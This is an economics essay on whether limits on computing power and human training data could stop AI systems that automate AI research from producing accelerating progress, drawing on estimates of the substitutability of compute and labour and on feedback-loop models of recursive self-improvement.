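Douglas and Verstyuk (2025), in *Progress in Artificial Intelligence and its Determinants*, give computing power a weight of only 0.20 and labour 0.80. They took these weights from the share of income that American research organisations pay to employees, and assumed that σ is 1. The weights roughly explain why AI papers and patents doubled every ten years while computing resources doubled every two. But performance on machine-learning tests doubled every 2.5 to 3 years, much faster than they predict. One likely reason is that the paper assumed AI used a constant share of all computing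 power, when its share had almost certainly risen. The weights also describe research organisations in general, so they are weak evidence about a company that trains frontier models.

### Two answers from the same companies

Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, looked at frontier companies directly. They gathered 27 yearly observations from OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024. If chips become cheaper relative to staff, a company should use more computing power per employee, and the size of the change indicates σ:

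research compute per employee = constant × (wage / price of compute)^σ

The estimated elasticity of substitution (σ) between computing power and labour was 2.58. If the price of computing power halves relative to wages, a company uses about six times as much of it per employee, so the two inputs seem to be strong substitutes.

Researchers may need to test ideas on models nearly as large as the best ones, and those models keep growing. Whitfill and Wu therefore also estimated σ using the number of experiments of that size a company could run, instead of its raw computing power. The estimate was −0.10. σ can't be negative in the model, but the estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero. If σ were zero, extra researchers would add nothing without more experiments.

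An invented example shows how the same history can support both answers. Suppose computing power becomes ten times cheaper while wages stay the same. A company's staff grows tenfold, and its research compute and largest training run both grow 1,000-fold. The tenfold fall in price has then come with a 100-fold rise in research compute per employee, and since 10² = 100, the elasticity of substitution, σ, is 2.

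However, an experiment as large as the biggest training run now costs 100 times as much, because it uses 1,000 times the computing power at a tenth of the price per unit. The company can still afford the same number of these experiments, which is a tenth as many per employee. With the price up 100-fold and use per employee down tenfold, σ is 0.5, because 100^0.5 = 10.

The choice between the two versions depends on whether small experiments can replace large ones. Engineers can often tune a small model and copy its settings to a large one, which favours the first version, but some faults appear only at full scale, which favours the second. The growth of computing power per researcher is evidence against a very low σ in the first version, because if σ were that low, extra chips would have become almost useless years ago.

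The data cannot settle the question because Whitfill and Wu had no direct figures for research compute. They took a press report that OpenAI had spent a third as much on research compute as on training compute in 2024, and applied that ratio to every company and year. This assumes that the number of large experiments a company could run never changed, and they warn that it could make the second estimate badly wrong.

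Later evidence suggests a very different ratio. Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, cite an Epoch AI estimate that final training runs took only 10 per cent of OpenAI's R&D compute in 2024. The other 90 per cent is nine times what the final runs used, whereas Whitfill and Wu assumed a third as much. This error would affect σ only if the ratio changed over time. Denain and Wu (2026), in *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, used evidence from the stock-market listings of two Chinese developers, MiniMax and Z.ai. They point out that the rest of R&D compute includes generating artificial data and training unreleased models, so not all of it is used for experiments.

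The other figures are rough too, because headcounts include staff who do no research and many of the wages come from job advertisements and salary websites. Most of the variation comes from companies growing over time, which makes it hard to separate the effect of prices from that of other changes.

The difference between the two answers has large consequences for forecasts. Suppose AI systems could fully replace researchers while the number of chips stayed fixed. Whitfill and Wu describe the improvement of algorithms as:

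improvement per year = θ × A^φ × F^λ

A is the quality of the algorithms, F is the research effort from the production function and θ is a constant. The exponent φ describes how past discoveries affect the rate of new ones, and λ, at most 1, allows for waste when many researchers work at once. If σ is above 1, better algorithms let the same chips run more AI researchers, and growth can keep accelerating if φ + λ exceeds 1. If σ is below 1, the fixed supply of chips limits F, so growth accelerates only if φ alone exceeds 1. But if φ exceeded 1, human researchers could have produced the same acceleration without AI, which Whitfill and Wu find implausible.

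One objection is that better algorithms also let researchers run more experiments on the same chips. If a new method halves the computing power needed to train a given model, they can run twice as many experiments on models of that kind. This gain disappears if they must always test ideas on the most capable model their chips can train.

### Is the feedback strong enough?

Cunningham and colleagues, nine economists including Whitfill and Wu, avoided choosing a value of σ. They asked how much an improvement in AI speeds up the next one, and when this feedback would keep accelerating progress without more researchers or chips. Their condition multiplies three numbers:

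return to research × gain in research effort from better AI × gain in AI from better algorithms > 1

They set the return to research at 1 because algorithmic efficiency and research effort had both roughly tripled each year. They measured AI quality with the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines the results of many tests into one score. In past data, a tripling of efficiency went with a rise of about 7 points. To sustain the acceleration, those 7 points would have to triple research effort in turn, so each point would have to raise research effort by roughly 15 per cent.

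Claude Opus 4.8 scores one point higher than Opus 4.7, so Anthropic would meet the condition if switching to the newer model made its research about 15 per cent more productive. Opus 4.8 scores 16 points higher than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which Anthropic released in February 2025, when the benefit of AI to engineers was uncertain. If research effort has quadrupled since then, as an Anthropic staff survey might suggest, the average gain is about 9 per cent per point. At that rate, tripling efficiency would less than double research effort, and the acceleration would fade.

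Even the 9 per cent may be too high, because the survey covered people's own output with Mythos Preview rather than Opus 4.8. If AI had doubled the pace of Anthropic's research as a whole, which the company did not yet believe in August, the gain would be only 4.4 per cent per point.

However, the recent gain per point could be higher than the average. Suppose the first 8 points raised research effort by 10 per cent in total, and the last 8 raised it 3.6-fold. The average would still be about 9 per cent per point, but each later point would have added about 17 per cent, which is above the threshold. Cunningham and colleagues think the gain per point is probably rising.

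The threshold is uncertain as well. They list estimates of how fast algorithms have improved that range from 1.5-fold a year for small models to tenfold a year for training as a whole. The table keeps their other assumptions fixed and recalculates the threshold for three of these estimates:

| Yearly gain in efficiency | Gain in research effort needed per point |
|---|---|
| 2.5-fold | 18% |
| 3-fold | 15% |
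| 10-fold | 7% |

With the highest estimate, 9 per cent per point would be enough. Research effort may also have grown faster than the economists assumed, which would raise the threshold. OpenAI reported in July 2026 that the share of its research compute devoted to internal coding agents had grown 100-fold in six months. In a METR note (2026), two of the economists call the calibration "very loose" and say they cannot rule out a long and rapid acceleration.

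An acceleration could also begin and then stop. Suppose training consists of two processes that each use half of the computing power, and agents can improve only one of them. Making that process 100 times as efficient reduces the total computing power needed from 1 to 0.505, so training becomes only 1.98 times as efficient, the same as in the first example with σ at 0.5. Some processes also have natural limits. A program that already uses half of a chip's capacity can at most double its speed.

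Better algorithms may also need larger training runs to be useful. Cunningham and colleagues assume that a gain in efficiency helps as much as an equal increase in training compute. But Gundlach and colleagues found that many past improvements worked best at large scale, which suggests that progress could slow if training compute stopped growing.

### Would a shortage of human data show?

Human data can go into the production function as a third input, D:

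Y = [aK^ρ + bL^ρ + cD^ρ]^(1/ρ), where a + b + c = 1

Suppose human data has a weight of only 0.05 and σ is 0.5. The developer increases computing power and research labour but cannot get any more human data. If it pays for each input according to what a little more would add, its spending changes like this:

| Computing power and labour | Human data | Output | Human data's share of spending |
|---|---|---|---|
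| 1 | 1 | 1 | 5% |
| 10 | 1 | 6.9 | 34% |
| 100 | 1 | 16.8 | 84% |

Human data starts as a minor expense but eventually limits progress, because output can never exceed 20. Human data could therefore become scarce later, even if it accounts for a small share of spending today.

A large share of spending doesn't prove a shortage. A developer that spends $1bn on tasks and can buy 10 per cent more at the same price isn't limited by the supply of tasks. Another may spend only $10m on a rare speciality and still have to postpone training because the few qualified reviewers are busy. Epoch AI's breakdown of spending at Anthropic, MiniMax and Z.ai doesn't show human data separately, because its categories are R&D compute, other compute, staff and everything else. Cunningham and colleagues found hardly any estimates of what developers spend on data, and suggest building some from the accounts of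 suppliers such as Surge AI.

Rising prices would be one sign of a shortage, but only if the work being compared is of the same difficulty and quality. If a developer used to pay $500 for an easy task and now pays $2,000 for a hard one, the price of comparable work may not have changed. Mercor's advertised average pay mixes many professions, so it cannot show whether pay for comparable work has risen. A supplier's growing sales are also ambiguous, because developers may be paying more for scarce work or may easily be able to buy more of it.

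Idle computing power would be stronger evidence of a shortage, but developers rarely have to leave chips unused for lack of tasks, because they can let a model make more attempts at old tasks or run less promising experiments. A shortage would then reduce the gains from each extra hour of computing, and outsiders cannot see those gains. Mechanize's calculation shows how poor tasks could waste computing power, but it does not measure how much developers actually waste.

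Delays are easier to interpret if a developer records their causes. The OPT-175B logbook, for example, mostly lists faulty machines, bugs and unstable training as causes. A similar record from a current reinforcement-learning project could show how often engineers waited for new tasks or for someone to repair a grader. Suppliers' complaints about slow quality control show that making tasks takes time, but a developer with other useful work for its chips may lose little by waiting for them.

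The most direct test is to spend more on one input and measure the improvement. Ho and Whitfill argue that the debate over research labour and computing power needs such experiments, because the existing data and assumptions are weaker than most people realise. Cunningham and colleagues suggest giving research teams random amounts of labour and computing power. They also suggest a cheaper alternative, which is to ask managers how much more progress their teams could make with twice the researchers, twice the computing power or both.

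Suppose a developer's managers expect 10 per cent more progress from doubling human data, 20 per cent from doubling computing power and 50 per cent from doubling both. Separate effects would multiply to 32 per cent (1.1 × 1.2 = 1.32), so the higher figure suggests that the inputs are complements. If doubling human data costs a tenth as much as doubling computing power, the developer gets more progress per dollar from data and should already have bought more of it. If it has the money but cannot find good tasks, human data is a binding limit.

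In Li and colleagues' small version of this test, extra labelled pictures helped an image model far less than extra training did. Nobody has published equivalent figures for frontier post-training, and such figures would depend on how developers count progress. Cunningham and colleagues cite Beren Millidge's argument that most algorithmic progress is really progress in data. If he is right, some of the gains that economists attribute to researchers and algorithms came from the people who supplied better examples.

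### Faster research and wider use

Human data could limit the spread of AI applications without slowing AI research much. Cunningham and colleagues distinguish the narrow abilities that improve algorithms from the broad abilities useful in the rest of the economy. An agent that speeds up training code can measure its result immediately, but it may learn nothing about how a hospital schedules operations. Algorithms could improve faster and faster while the hospital still waited for suitable data, tests and staff to install the system.

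AI developers also have an advantage when they automate their own research. As Forethought points out, they have full access to the workplace where the agents will be used, and can study each mistake and write new training examples to correct it. To automate legal work, they need access to law firms and their files. A shortage of legal training tasks is therefore weak evidence of a limit on AI research, and a surplus of programming tasks is weak evidence that applications will spread quickly.

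Surveys of businesses suggest that their use of AI has lagged behind what it can do. Cunningham and colleagues cite a survey of over 5,000 executives in which nine in ten said that AI had not affected their firm's productivity or employment in the past three years. On average, the executives expected AI to raise productivity by 1.4 per cent over the next three years.

Slow adoption can eventually slow research too, because customers' payments help finance chips and human data, and everyday use produces new training examples. Cunningham and colleagues note that developers currently get most of their money from investors rather than customers, so they can keep buying chips and human data as long as investors expect the applications to arrive.
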